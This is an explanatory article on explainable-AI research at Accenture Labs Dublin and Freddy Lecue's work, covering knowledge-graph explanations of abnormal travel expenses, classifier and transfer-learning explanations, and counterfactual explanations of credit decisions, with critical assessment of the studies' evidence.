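# Explainable AI research at Accenture Labs and the work of Freddy Lecue

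## Accenture Labs, Freddy Lecue and the problem of unexplained predictions

Explainable AI is the study of methods that give people reasons for an AI system's outputs. The problem is decades old, but it became pressing in the 2010s with the spread of machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from example data. Such a program can be accurate yet give the person who must act on its output only a number. Accenture Labs, the research arm of the consulting company Accenture, worked on this problem at its Dublin laboratory from 2016, and the computer scientist Freddy Lecue led AI research and development there until 2018. The laboratory had two main techniques. One used stored facts about the world to explain unusual business events, such as an oddly expensive hotel bill. The other explained why a loan was refused by identifying changes that would have led to its approval.

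### The Dublin laboratory and its customers

Accenture (2015) announced the laboratory on 5 November 2015 as the newest site in a research network that also included San Jose, Arlington, Sophia Antipolis in France, Beijing and Bangalore. The company, which then had more than 358,000 people, wanted to use AI in its consulting and in the work it ran for clients, such as procurement and customer support. Financial services was among the industries it planned to serve. The opening came with a grant to the Insight Centre for Data Analytics at University College Dublin for research on how humans and machines can work together.

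Explanation is not among the aims in that announcement. The university grant comes closest, and the lab probably took up the subject later, through the researchers it hired and the problems its clients brought. Most of those clients had to justify their decisions to someone else. For example, software that marks one travel expense claim in a thousand as abnormal saves an auditor a lot of reading, but she can hardly ask an employee to repay money just because the software marked a claim. Accenture's AIFS system, which detected, explained and predicted abnormal travel expenses, was meant for this kind of work.

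Lenders faced a harder constraint in regulation. SCAI's *Dr Chen Jiahao*, a speaker profile from a Singapore conference on AI, describes how Chen deployed a model based on decades-old statistics instead of the latest neural network. He had found that banking regulations require models whose behaviour people can understand, and that a bank must prove a model does not discriminate before using it. Chen later started the responsible machine learning group at the American bank Capital One. American law also requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, so a lender that does not know those reasons would struggle to comply.

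In Europe, the pressure came from data protection law. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Almost all of Lecue's time at Accenture fell between those dates. Under the regulation, a company that makes an important decision about a person by wholly automated means must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers have disagreed ever since about how much this requires. On a narrow reading, a general description of the system is enough, but on a broad one, each person can ask for the reasons in their own case, which a company with an opaque model would have serious difficulty providing.

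### Lecue's career

Before joining Accenture, Lecue researched software that reasons over structured facts. According to the Knowledge Graph Conference's *Freddy Lecue* page, he was a research engineer at Orange Labs, the research arm of the French telecoms company Orange, from 2005 to 2008, then a research fellow at the University of Manchester until 2011, and then lead investigator in large-scale reasoning systems at IBM Research until 2016. He stayed in Dublin when he moved from IBM to Accenture.

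The same page lists him as AI R&D Lead at Accenture. His biography for *On Explainable AI*, a 2023 tutorial at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), gives his Accenture title as "principal scientist and research manager" and describes his work on systems that combine learning with reasoning. In January 2019 he became Chief AI Scientist at CortAIx, the Montreal AI centre of the French defence and aerospace company Thales, and he held a parallel research post with the WIMMICS team at Inria, the French national institute for computer science.

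He left Thales in August 2022 to become an AI research director at J.P. Morgan in New York. He probably still works there, since *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024), which he co-supervised, lists the bank as his affiliation. A defence contractor like Thales and a bank like J.P. Morgan can't easily act on a prediction that nobody can justify.

### Black boxes and what it means to explain one

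A *black-box model* is one whose workings its users cannot see or follow. Suppose a neural network takes forty facts about a loan applicant as input and returns a 31% risk of default. An engineer can print every number inside the network, but the printout will not help the loan officer understand why the answer was 31% and not 10%.

Compare a linear model, which computes its output as a weighted sum:

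$$y = a_0 + k_1x_1 + k_2x_2 + \dots + k_nx_n$$

Here each $x$ is a fact about the applicant, each $k$ is the weight the model gives to that fact, and $a_0$ is a baseline. If $x_1$ counts missed payments and $k_1$ is 0.04, each missed payment adds 0.04 to the score, which anyone can check. But Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that the weights stop being a reliable guide when the facts depend on one another, as income and savings usually do. They also say that more accurate families of models tend to be harder to understand, at least on complex problems. On simple problems, a simple model is often just as accurate.

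A lender that wants to keep its neural network can ask for a *post-hoc explanation*, meaning one produced after the fact for a model that was not built to be understood. A common recipe is to run the network on, say, 1,000 old applications, record what it decides, and train a small decision tree to imitate those decisions. The tree might read: refuse if the applicant has missed more than two payments and owes more than 40% of a year's income. People can follow that. Whether they should believe it depends on *fidelity*, which is how closely the explanation matches what the model actually computes. For an imitation tree $g$ and a network $f$, the simplest measure is the share of cases in which they agree:

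$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=f(x_i)]$$

The term inside the sum is 1 when the two decisions match and 0 when they differ. If the tree matches the network on 930 of the 1,000 applications, fidelity is 93%, and the tree gives the other 70 applicants a rule that does not lead to the decision they received. Even when the decisions match, the reasons may differ, because the tree may rely on missed payments while the network relies on a postcode that tends to go with them. Mumuni and Mumuni call the same property faithfulness and warn that post-hoc methods can lose it.

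Some systems avoid the gap by making the explanation part of the computation. In the method of Nguyen and colleagues, a language model splits a question about a table into small steps and turns each into a database command. The database runs the commands in order, and the last one returns the answer. The list of commands serves as the explanation, and because those commands produced the answer, the researchers claim 100% faithfulness. This holds for how the commands lead to the answer, but the language model's choice of steps remains unexplained.

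Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were useful to readers. In one test, forward simulation, a judge sees the table, the question and the explanation, but not the answer, and has to predict what the model answered. A method can have perfect fidelity and still fail this test, for instance if its single database command is too long to read.

The remaining two terms concern knowledge that lies outside any model. A *knowledge graph* stores facts as entities and the named relations between them, such as "Austin hosts a music festival". Software can start from the city on a hotel bill and follow the relation to the festival. An *ontology* is a formal vocabulary of categories and their relations, from which software can draw logical conclusions. If the ontology classifies music festivals as public events, the software can conclude that Austin hosts a public event, even though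 nobody entered that fact. Google introduced the name "knowledge graph" in 2012, according to *Trust and Accountability in Knowledge Graph-Based AI for Self Determination* (Domingue, Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025). But the idea owes much to the Semantic Web, which began in about 2001 as an effort to publish data on the web in a form that machines can interpret.

### Explaining the model and explaining the event

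It is easy to confuse why a model marked the hotel bill as abnormal with why the bill was high. Suppose a model marks a $420 night in Austin as abnormal. It may have done so because the price was two and a half times the usual price for that city in its data. The room may have cost that much because a festival had filled the hotels that week.

If the model had no information about festivals, the festival played no part in its output, and an explanation that mentions it explains the price rather than the output. That explanation may be true and useful, but fidelity is the wrong test for it because nothing in the model corresponds to it. It needs evidence that the festival took place in Austin on those dates and pushed prices up. An explanation of the price can also be right when an explanation of the output is wrong, and vice versa. For example, the festival might be real while the model reacted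 to a typing error in the currency field.

Which question matters depends on who is asking. The auditor mostly wants to know about the event, because she must decide whether the employee did anything wrong. A regulator who suspects a lender of discrimination wants to know about the model, and a plausible story about the applicant's finances would only distract from that. Loan applicants are in between. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) considers an applicant who may have a right to a clear explanation under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. She receives a counterfactual explanation (the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output) and starts following it, assuming it will still hold when she is two years older. With a complex model it may not, so an explanation that was correct about the model when she received it could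 still be bad advice.

### Lecue's case for outside knowledge

Lecue argues that explanations need knowledge from outside a model's training data. He set out this argument most fully in *On The Role of Knowledge Graphs in Explainable AI*. He published the paper after leaving Accenture; it lists his affiliations as Thales and Inria, and its references run into 2019. It is a position paper and a review, not a record of what the Dublin group built.

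The paper covers ten fields of AI, from machine learning to robotics. For each, Lecue describes what needs explaining, which methods exist, where they fall short and what a knowledge graph could add. In machine learning, he objects that existing methods explain predictions using only the features (columns) in the dataset. They rank the features by importance, or they point to similar cases, typical examples or counterfactuals. If the columns are city, price and date, every explanation will be about city, price and date. Lecue calls this a flat representation of data that leaves out context, and he wants explanations to go beyond correlation and numerical similarity.

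He finds similar faults elsewhere. A saliency map colours the pixels that most affected an image classifier's output, but the viewer has to recognise the coloured patch as, for example, a wheel. Planning software can justify its plan in terms of its own actions and starting conditions, but only experts in the task will understand the explanation. Each system lacks a layer that connects its internal terms to things people have names for, and Lecue thinks knowledge graphs can provide one.

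Where the graph is used makes a large difference, though Lecue moves between the options without dwelling on this. He suggests building it into the model, through neural networks with layers for logic and inputs that carry defined meanings. An explanation in those terms could have high fidelity, since the model would be computing with the concepts the explanation cites. But the model would have to be redesigned, and Mumuni and Mumuni caution that such constraints can reduce accuracy. Lecue also suggests using the graph alongside existing methods, for example to choose comparison cases by meaning instead of by numerical distance. This is much easier to do, but it has the same problem as the festival example, because what makes the explanation richer is information the model never used.

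Lecue claims too much about causes when he writes that knowledge graphs support "inference and causation natively". A graph can store a relation named "causes", but somebody has to establish the cause before entering it. A graph that only places a festival and a high price in the same week shows another correlation, though perhaps a more interesting one than the table could offer. Lecue also assumes that explanations will increase users' trust, and he reports no experiments on that or anything else. Most of the paper's proposals are about what knowledge graphs "could" do, and he concludes that the question is still open in every area of AI.

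Lecue (2021) gave the talk *On the role of knowledge graphs in explainable machine learning* while he was at Thales. His example was a system that recognises a warfare mine only by its likeness to earlier observations. He presented software that explains such recognitions using a graph of 4,233,000 resources.

### Where the idea stands

Lecue has kept working on it. His page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2024 paper on "knowledge-aware" interpretation of individual neurons in a network that classifies scenes. The wider field has put much of its effort elsewhere. Mumuni and Mumuni mention knowledge graphs once in the introduction to their survey, to cite another review, but give a whole section to using language models and vision-language models to explain other systems. These models can supply the everyday vocabulary that Lecue wanted from a graph, without anyone having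 to build the graph first. But they are black boxes themselves, so a fluent explanation from one of them raises the question of fidelity again.

Specialists seem to see the two approaches as complementary. Domingue and colleagues, reporting on a January 2025 research seminar, treat it as settled that knowledge graphs give machine learning context and meaning, which is close to Lecue's position, and describe combining the graphs with language models as an active research topic. They still list how to trust the output as an open question. Errors in a graph carry over into any explanation based on it. One participant, Piero Bonatti of the University of Naples, observed that both people and AI programs now fill these graphs from many kinds of sources, and that both the contents and the inferences drawn from them need to be reliable.

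The other obstacle has been that building a graph usually takes a lot of experts' time. Yang (2024), in *Graphusion*, used language models to extract one from free text and reported scores of 2.92 out of 3 for identifying entities and 2.37 for recognising the relations between them. The lower score matters more here, because the relation between the festival and the city is what would explain the hotel bill.

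## Explanations built from knowledge graphs

Lecue, who also publishes as Lécué, built working systems before he made the general case for knowledge graphs. *Using Semantic Web Technologies for Explaining and Predicting Abnormal Expenses* (Lécué, Vard and Wu, 2016) demonstrated an early version of AIFS. It used standard statistics to find abnormal hotel prices in more than 500 cities and a knowledge graph to explain and predict them. *Explaining and Predicting Abnormal Expenses at Large Scale* (Lecue and Wu, 2017) described a fuller version, in which structured knowledge also helps determine which expenses are abnormal.

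They started from the 2015 travel expenses of 191,346 Accenture employees. To each expense they added facts about the employee's job, the city and events there. The events came from the listings sites Eventbrite and Eventful and a worldwide news feed. General facts came from Wikidata and DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. Only eight of the resulting 50 features describe the expense itself.

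### How AIFS flags an expense

Lecue and Wu's running example is a $550 hotel bill from Austin for 3 to 5 August 2015. AIFS first collects similar past expenses. It compares their descriptions through an ontology, so a bill from a different city can count as similar if the circumstances match. One match is a $630 hotel bill from San Jose for two nights in the same week, submitted by an employee of similar rank. Both cities had more than six conferences that week.

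From the similar expenses, AIFS learns rules of the form "if the conditions $G$ hold, then $h$ follows". It filters them by two standard measures:

$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{cases where } G \text{ and } h \text{ hold}}{\text{all cases}} \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{\text{cases where } G \text{ and } h \text{ hold}}{\text{cases where } G \text{ holds}}$$

If 60 of 1,000 similar bills meet a rule's conditions and auditors labelled 54 of those 60 abnormal, the rule has 5.4% support and 90% confidence. AIFS keeps a rule only if both numbers exceed their thresholds. In the Austin example, it keeps one rule, which classes a hotel bill as highly abnormal if the employee's career level is 6 or below, the city had at least six conferences that week, and the amount is higher than 90% of comparable expenses.

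Audit experts produced the labels by grading 106,809 North American and European expenses over 89 days. That is about 1,200 a day, so unless the team was large, the experts can't have thought much about most expenses.

AIFS then checks whether each rule's conclusion is logically consistent with its background knowledge. If the conclusion passes and the bill meets the rule's conditions, AIFS flags the bill. When AIFS forecasts prices, the same kind of check would reject a forecast of ordinary hotel prices during a large music festival.

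### From the flag to a cause

Lecue and Wu wanted to tell auditors what caused the flagged expense. The rule that produced the flag would explain the flag faithfully, but other expense systems could already report their own hand-written rules.

AIFS therefore finds causes in a separate step, using a history of solved cases. Experts had assigned causes to 8,324 of the abnormal expenses in the labelled set. For a newly flagged expense, the software retrieves the cases with the most similar city, events and type of expense, and scores each possible cause by how often it explained them:

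$$\text{score}(e) = 100 \times P(e \mid x, c)$$

Here $e$ is the cause, $x$ is the abnormal expense and $c$ is its context. In the week of the August bill, Austin had 30 conferences, two concerts and many minor events. AIFS shortlists only the events that resemble ones the experts had blamed for abnormal expenses in similar cities.

Lecue and Wu do not give scores for that bill, but they do for another Austin expense, from October 2015:

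| Kind of cause | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Social dynamics | Events with five or fewer Accenture employees attending | 89 |
| Time | Seasonal effects | 5 |
| Behavioural | Recurring patterns that suggest fraud by the employee | 2 |
| Business dynamics | Events with more than five Accenture employees attending | 2 |
| City capacity | Number of hotel rooms, population density and the like | 2 |

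A second level of detail gives a music festival, held from 2 to 11 October, a weight of 94%.

The score of 89 means that experts had accepted outside events as the cause of 89% of the similar abnormal expenses. It does not measure the festival's share of the extra cost or AIFS's confidence in the explanation. Because AIFS relies on the experts' past judgments, it will repeat their error if they tended to blame festivals too readily.

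The case history also cannot show that festivals raise prices, because it contains only abnormal expenses. One would also need to know how many employees paid a normal price during similar festivals. Lecue and Wu counted an average of 187 social events per city per day, so an abnormal expense will nearly always coincide with an event that could be blamed for it. Lecue and colleagues had described the 2016 version as exposing "causation" between events and expenses. The 2017 paper uses the more careful terms correlation and "potential causation".

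The flagging rule makes this even harder. In Lecue and Wu's account, such rules compare an employee with similar employees in cities with similar events. If the August bill is high even for a city full of conferences, the conferences can't explain why it stands out from that group, though they may well explain why it is higher than in a quiet week. But an auditor who wants to know whether the employee overspent needs the comparison with that group, and the list of causes doesn't address it.

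### What the tests measured

Lecue and Wu tested the explanations by comparing up to ten of them with those that business experts gave. Precision is the share of the system's explanations that the experts also gave, and recall is the share of the experts' explanations that the system found. Precision was 22% and recall 14% with a tenth of the case history, 54% and 41% with half of it, and 89% and 78% with all of it. Both were still rising when the full history was used, so more cases would probably have helped. The steep rise also suggests that AIFS depends on having similar cases in its history, which would make it weakest on new kinds of events.

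These results show good agreement with experts, but they aren't evidence that the experts were right. Lecue and Wu don't describe any independent check, such as asking hotels why they charged what they did.

They also tested how much the choice of logic mattered. AIFS uses OWL EL, a restricted ontology language that cannot express "or" or "only" but lets software draw conclusions quickly. Its explanations were on average 4.7% less accurate than with a much richer language, which seems a reasonable trade-off. Building the full explanation model took 286 minutes, after which each explanation took about a second.

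The same rules can forecast prices. With data up to 3 June 2016, AIFS predicted an average expense of $335 per employee in Paris on 10 June, compared with the usual figure of about $191. It identified the opening match of the European football championship as the main cause, although music events were the most common type of event that day. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of a statistical method from 2004, but took longer to compute. *KnowGraph* (2024), which combines a learned model with logical reasoning, supports the idea that logic can help with detection. It beat other methods at finding collusion on eBay and intrusions in company networks. Schulze and Dengel used an accounting knowledge graph to predict which account to credit for an invoice, with explainability as a key requirement.

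The reported error rates for AIFS are harder to interpret. Lecue and Wu give 8.6% false positives, which they define as normal expenses flagged as abnormal, and 9.7% false negatives. They also report 10.5 million abnormal expenses among 1.34 billion, or 0.8%. Flagging 8.6% of all normal expenses would have produced about 114 million false flags. So either 8.6% is the share of flags that were wrong, which would be a good result, or it comes from a test set with far more abnormal expenses than usual, in which case the error rate in real use is unknown. The rules were also unstable, since 22% of them changed when the data grew from six months to twelve.

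The total of 1.34 billion is doubtful. Lecue and Wu report a mean of 43.38 items per employee per fortnight, which for 191,346 employees comes to about 216 million a year. They also give the same total for both the calendar year 2015 and a test period of 429 days. Accenture reports about 26 million expense lines a year on its undated *anomaly detection* page. Different ways of counting items could explain some of the roughly 50-fold gap between that figure and 1.34 billion, but hardly all of it.

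Lecue and Wu project that Accenture could save 7.8% of its travel spending by enforcing the learned rules on future trips, but they don't report that the company tried this. They also write that auditors used AIFS every day and had less need to ask employees for justifications, though they give no figures for that. No trial compared auditors who saw the explanations with auditors who did not, so nobody knows whether the explanations improved the auditors' decisions.

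It is also unclear how long AIFS stayed in use. Accenture describes manually designed rules that flagged about 10% of expenses for audit, and a newer AI system that looks for outliers in expense, time and location data. Accenture mentions neither AIFS nor outside events. Such tools are still not standard elsewhere. Fewer than 30% of travel buyers say they use AI for expense auditing and fraud detection, according to Business Travel News' *AI Auditing Fraud Detection Tops Satisfaction Levels*.

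### Explaining advice about risky contracts

The Dublin group did ask users about a second system, described in *Personalizing Actions in Context for Risk Management using Semantic Web Technologies* (Wu, Lécué and colleagues, 2017). Accenture assessed the risk of about 80,000 client contracts a year and assigned the risky ones to its more than 3,000 quality assurance directors. An existing tool recommended actions to them based on five years of records. But the recommendations came from meeting notes, and a director new to a contract might not know what "MLR" stood for or who the people were. The new system explains the recommendations and leaves the director to rank them.

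The software first picks out the important terms in an action. It then looks them up in a knowledge graph of company and public data and retrieves facts up to two steps away. Finally, it uses a profile of what the director already knows to remove facts she doesn't need. For an action that mentions John Doe and an MLR, a director who knows Doe sees only his supervisor's name and the fact that a Management Level Review is a type of project review.

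Twenty directors chose actions with the old method, then with the new one, and rated both from 1 to 5. Overall satisfaction with the new method averaged 4.04, ranging from 4.55 among directors with under three months in the role to 3.65 among those with over a year. The most experienced directors trusted the system more. They gave an average rating of 4.75 to the statement that it makes no mistakes, compared with 3.55 from the newest directors. Wu and colleagues think the experienced directors trusted the system because it showed them things they already knew. If so, the newest directors were less able to check the explanations, although they needed them most.

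The study is weak evidence for anything beyond that. Everyone used the old method first, so practice may have made the new one seem easier. Three of the average ratings for the old method are below 1, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. Wu and colleagues conclude that directors could choose actions that "better mitigate the risk", but they did not measure the effect on any contract. The directors' complaints are probably more useful. Some found the graphs hard to navigate and asked for sentences instead.

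### Explaining a classifier

Both systems explain something other than a model's output. In *Semantic Explanations of Predictions*, Lécué and Wu (2018) instead tried to explain why a classifier gave a case one label rather than another. They wanted the explanation to use everyday concepts. They also wanted it to include a contrast, because social science research suggests that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another.

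Their method begins by selecting informative cases from the training data. Some are close to the case in question, and others are meant to show where the classifier's decision changes. The paper covers two types of classifier. The simpler one, logistic regression, separates the classes where a weighted sum equals zero, so the distance of a case from that boundary is:

$$d(x) = \frac{|w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n|}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2}}$$

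Here each $x_i$ is a feature of the case and each $w_i$ is its weight. The method keeps training cases with a small $d$. The other type, k-nearest neighbours, gives a case the majority label of the $k$ most similar training cases. For this type, Lécué and Wu use the convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the data points. This choice is questionable because the hull passes through the most extreme cases, while the label changes wherever the majority among the neighbours does, which is often in the middle of the data.

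Next, the method translates the selected cases into concepts from an ontology and searches for a small set of more general concepts that covers them. It does this separately for cases with the same label and cases with the opposite label, then removes the overlap. For example, if one group yields "graduate student" and the other "PhD student", "master's student" remains.

Lécué and Wu work through one example from a dataset of 306 patients who had breast cancer surgery in Chicago between 1958 and 1970. The dataset lists each patient's age, year of operation and number of lymph nodes with cancer. The example is a 30-year-old patient who had surgery in 1964, had one affected node and was predicted to survive at least five years. The method's explanation for this prediction is "The Silent Generation" (people born between 1925 and 1941), in contrast to the older "G.I. Generation".

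This explanation is unhelpful because the generation only restates the patient's age and the date more vaguely, and it suggests that her birth cohort mattered when the model had no such information. The method also dropped "no positive nodes" from the reasons for survival because that concept appeared on both sides, although the number of affected nodes is among the best-known predictors of survival. The list of neighbours that voted is already a faithful explanation of a k-nearest-neighbours model's prediction. Lécué and Wu write that they aim for informativeness, not a complete account of "correct" explanations, but they report no fidelity test or user study, so even the informativeness is unproven.

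### Explaining why learning transfers

The last of these papers, *Knowledge-based Transfer Learning Explanation* (2018), is about transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task to improve a model for another. Chen, Lécué and colleagues applied it to flight delays in the United States. In their example, a model trained on Delta flights from Chicago to Los Angeles improves predictions for American Airlines flights from Chicago to San Francisco but worsens them for JetBlue flights from Los Angeles to New York. They wanted to explain why to people without technical training.

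They defined 92 tasks, each a combination of airline, origin and destination, and tried every transfer from one to another, 8,372 in all. For each transfer they copied part of a neural network to the new task in two ways, either leaving the copied part fixed or training it further. They combined the results into one score:

$$\text{transferability} = \frac{\text{gain with further training} - \text{loss with the copied part fixed}}{2}$$

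They then described every task with statements from an ontology and DBpedia, and looked for statements whose presence in both tasks correlated with the score. The ontology helped catch bad matches. For example, a search for Los Angeles airport by name can return a song called "L.A. International Airport", which the software rejects because a location cannot be a song.

A statement counts as an explanation if its correlation with the score is at least 0.1 in either direction and is statistically significant. This is a very low threshold, since a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variation. About 30% of statements passed. The transfers were not independent, because each task appears in 182 of them; if they had been, chance alone should have let far fewer statements pass. Combinations of statements had stronger correlations. For example, transfers worked better when both tasks involved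 large, publicly listed airlines and destinations in California, with a correlation of 0.35. The strongest combinations of four statements averaged 0.78, but only 0.2% of such combinations qualified, and choosing the best of a huge number of candidates will always turn up some high correlations. Chen and colleagues did not report whether these correlations held on new routes.

They also did not show the explanations to non-experts, the intended audience. A follow-up, *Human-centric Transfer Learning Explanation via Knowledge Graph* (2019), lists two core problems still to solve: evaluating explanations and matching data to the right entries in a knowledge graph.

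## Explaining credit decisions by what would change them

The laboratory's research on credit includes *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018), by Mc Grath, Costabello, Lecue and four colleagues. It explains each decision using only the applicant's own data and the model's output, without a knowledge graph. In the paper's example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns $30,000 a year and has a balance of $200. The lender tells her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned $35,000 and had a balance of $400.

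Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed values. If the model approves the application, the counterfactual is true, however the model works internally. This makes it safer than an imitation tree, which may give a rule that the model doesn't follow. But a counterfactual covers only the applicant as she is and one altered version of her, so it doesn't show what the model does for other inputs.

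### Finding the smallest change

The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and two colleagues proposed the basic method in 2017. It searches for an altered applicant $x'$ who is close to the real applicant $x$ and whose score $f(x')$ is close to a target $y'$, by minimising a loss function:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,x',y',\lambda)=\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises changing the applicant. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the first term counts. The distance $d$ adds up the changes across all $p$ features:

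$$d(x,x')=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{|x_j-x'_j|}{\mathrm{MAD}_j}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_j$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $j$, meaning the median distance between an applicant's value and the median value. Dividing by it puts dollars and numbers of accounts on a common scale. It also gives a change more weight if the feature varies little between applicants.

In an example with invented numbers, a model approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and savings of $2,000 scores 0.40. Each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.01 and each extra $1,000 of savings adds 0.02, so she needs either $10,000 more income or $5,000 more savings. If the MAD is $10,000 for income and $2,000 for savings, dividing each change by its MAD gives a distance of 1 for income and 2.5 for savings. The method therefore selects the income change, although the savings change is smaller in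 dollars. Making half of each change would give a distance of 1.75.

Suppose the lender sets the target at 0.51 and accepts any score within 0.01 of it. With $\lambda=40$, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best option is to change nothing. With $\lambda=100$, the search settles on an income of $36,000 and a score of 0.46, which is still too low. With $\lambda=500$, it reaches an income of $40,000 and a score of 0.50, and stops because that score is close enough to the target.

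Mc Grath and colleagues automate this. Their program starts from the record of a randomly chosen applicant, minimises the loss with a general-purpose method that needs only the model's outputs, and raises $\lambda$ in steps until the score is close enough to the target. Repeating the search from other random records can produce alternative explanations for the applicant whose decision is being explained. The search doesn't rule out impossible values, so someone has to set limits on the features by hand.

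### Margins and weights

Mc Grath and colleagues made two additions. The first is for accepted applicants, whom the usual method ignores because they have no refusal to overturn. The program sets the decision boundary, a score of 0.5, as its target and reports how far the applicant is from it. In one illustration, the lender tells an accepted applicant that it would have refused her if her revolving balances had been 55% of her credit limits, her instalment debts had been 93% of the original loans, and 68% of her accounts had carried a balance. She can use this *positive counterfactual* as a safety margin when she considers borrowing more.

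The display is easy to misread because it shows a separate tolerance for each feature. The three values belong to one hypothetical applicant, so someone who exceeds one of them may still be approved if the other two stay low. Staying below all three guarantees approval only if the model's score never rises with debt, which many black-box models don't guarantee.

The second addition is a weight $\theta_j$ for each feature:

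$$d_2(x,x')=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{|x_j-x'_j|}{\mathrm{MAD}_j}\,\theta_j$$

Because the weight multiplies the penalty for a change, a favoured feature needs a low weight. In the invented example, a weight of 0.3 on savings would cut the penalty for saving $5,000 from 2.5 to 0.75, and the method would recommend saving instead of earning more.

Mc Grath and colleagues derive weights in two ways. The first uses global importance, measured by how much a feature differs between good and bad borrowers compared with how much it varies within each group. Important features get high values on this measure, so the program has to invert them, but the paper does not explain how. The second favours features that tend to differ between the applicant and the 20 most similar applicants who got the desired result.

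Global importance is an odd choice given the reasons for having weights. Mc Grath and colleagues point out that some people find it easier to save more and others to spend less, and that nobody can change how many payments they missed in the past six months. Global importance doesn't measure whether or how easily an applicant can change a feature. Missed payments probably separate good borrowers from bad ones rather well, so the weights could favour a feature that applicants can't change.

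### The test on home equity loans

The test used 9,870 records and 22 features from the HELOC dataset. Mc Grath and colleagues describe 5,000 of the records as accepted applications, but Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) report in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* that the label shows whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. "Approved" in this experiment therefore means that the model predicts repayment, and the explanations do not describe any real lender's decisions.

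Mc Grath and colleagues trained four classifiers and generated 5,000 explanations for each. The last three columns give the average number of features that an explanation changed:

| Classifier | Accuracy | No weights | Importance weights | Neighbour weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73% | 4.86 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Neural network | 71% | 8.88 | 8.34 | 8.45 |
| Gradient boosting | 74% | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
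| Linear support vector machine | 73% | 2.50 | 2.01 | 2.44 |

Importance weights shortened the explanations by 11.2% on average, with reductions of almost 20% for the two linear models, 6% for the neural network and less than 1% for gradient boosting. Neighbour weights shortened them by under 3% on average. The choice of classifier mattered far more than the weights did.

Some of the gain may come from the weights making up for a weak search. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine both have flat decision boundaries. With this distance, the smallest change that crosses such a boundary normally alters one feature, as in the invented example, or a few if the first reaches its limit. Averages of 4.86 and 2.50 suggest that the search often stopped at a larger change than necessary. It starts from a different applicant's record, where most features differ, so it could easily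 leave unnecessary changes in place. Mc Grath and colleagues also suspected that the weights helped the search to settle, but left the question for later.

They used the length of a counterfactual as a stand-in for its interpretability, citing research on the limits of short-term memory. They ran no tests with people, and they list the claim that shorter counterfactuals are easier to interpret among the things still to check.

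Later evidence gives that claim only weak support. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 206 people rated 30 explanations. Satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested change seemed feasible and whether people trusted it to work. Complexity was largely independent of the other ratings, and dissatisfied people complained of explanations that were too simple as well as too complex. The participants judged hypothetical cases, though, and a refused applicant might have less patience with a long list of changes.

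### Whether a lender needs a black box

A more basic objection is that a lender could use logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read, instead of a black-box model that needs explaining. Logistic regression was right 73% of the time, and the best black-box model 74%.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that people should build models that are understandable from the start. Her team had entered the FICO challenge, which used the same HELOC data. According to Rudin and Radin's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it, but one team ignored the rules and built a fully interpretable model. The team's original entry,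 *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), describes the task more loosely, saying that FICO wanted an explainable model but did not necessarily ask for one that people could follow in full.

The team's model sorts 23 features into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. Each group $k$ has a small model that estimates the risk of default by itself, and a second layer combines the ten estimates:

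$$r_k(x)=\sigma\Big(b_k+\sum_{p\in P_k}f_p(x_p)\Big)\qquad r(x)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k\,r_k(x)\Big)$$

Here $P_k$ is the set of features in the group, $f_p$ assigns points according to the range a feature falls in, $\alpha_k$ is the group's weight, and $b_k$ and $b$ are baselines. For example, an external credit rating of 33 earns 1.799 points. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The team also constrained the points so that, for instance, a longer credit history can never raise the predicted risk.

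In tests by Chen, Lin and colleagues, this model reached 73.8% accuracy, effectively tying with the best neural network at 73.1%. FICO gave the team its Recognition Award. Simple models needed some data preparation to perform this well, however. When the team divided the raw features into ranges, the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression rose from 69.9% to 73.1%.

A defender of black boxes can reply that HELOC suits simple models because its features are already meaningful summaries of a credit history. A lender working from raw bank transactions, for example, might gain more from a complicated model. One percentage point could also be worth a lot of money across a large loan book. The Duke team mentions that a lender may also want a black box to keep its formula as a "secret sauce", though that doesn't help the applicant.

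Rudin's objection seems right for HELOC, but it is a stronger argument against black boxes than against counterfactuals, because an applicant who can read every weight in a scorecard still has to work out the easiest way to get approved. A program can do that for her, and if the model is linear, it can find the exact answer.

### Whether applicants can follow the advice

An explanation helps an applicant get a loan only if she can make the change it suggests and the lender then approves her. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) studied the first condition in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*. American lenders usually tell refused applicants which features counted most against them. When a model refused one applicant, a standard method picked four such features, but changing them was either impossible or would not have led to approval. Changes to her monthly income or credit lines would have got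 her approved.

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking each feature by the share of possible changes to it that lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\big(f(x+a)=\text{approve}\mid a\in A_j(x)\big)$$

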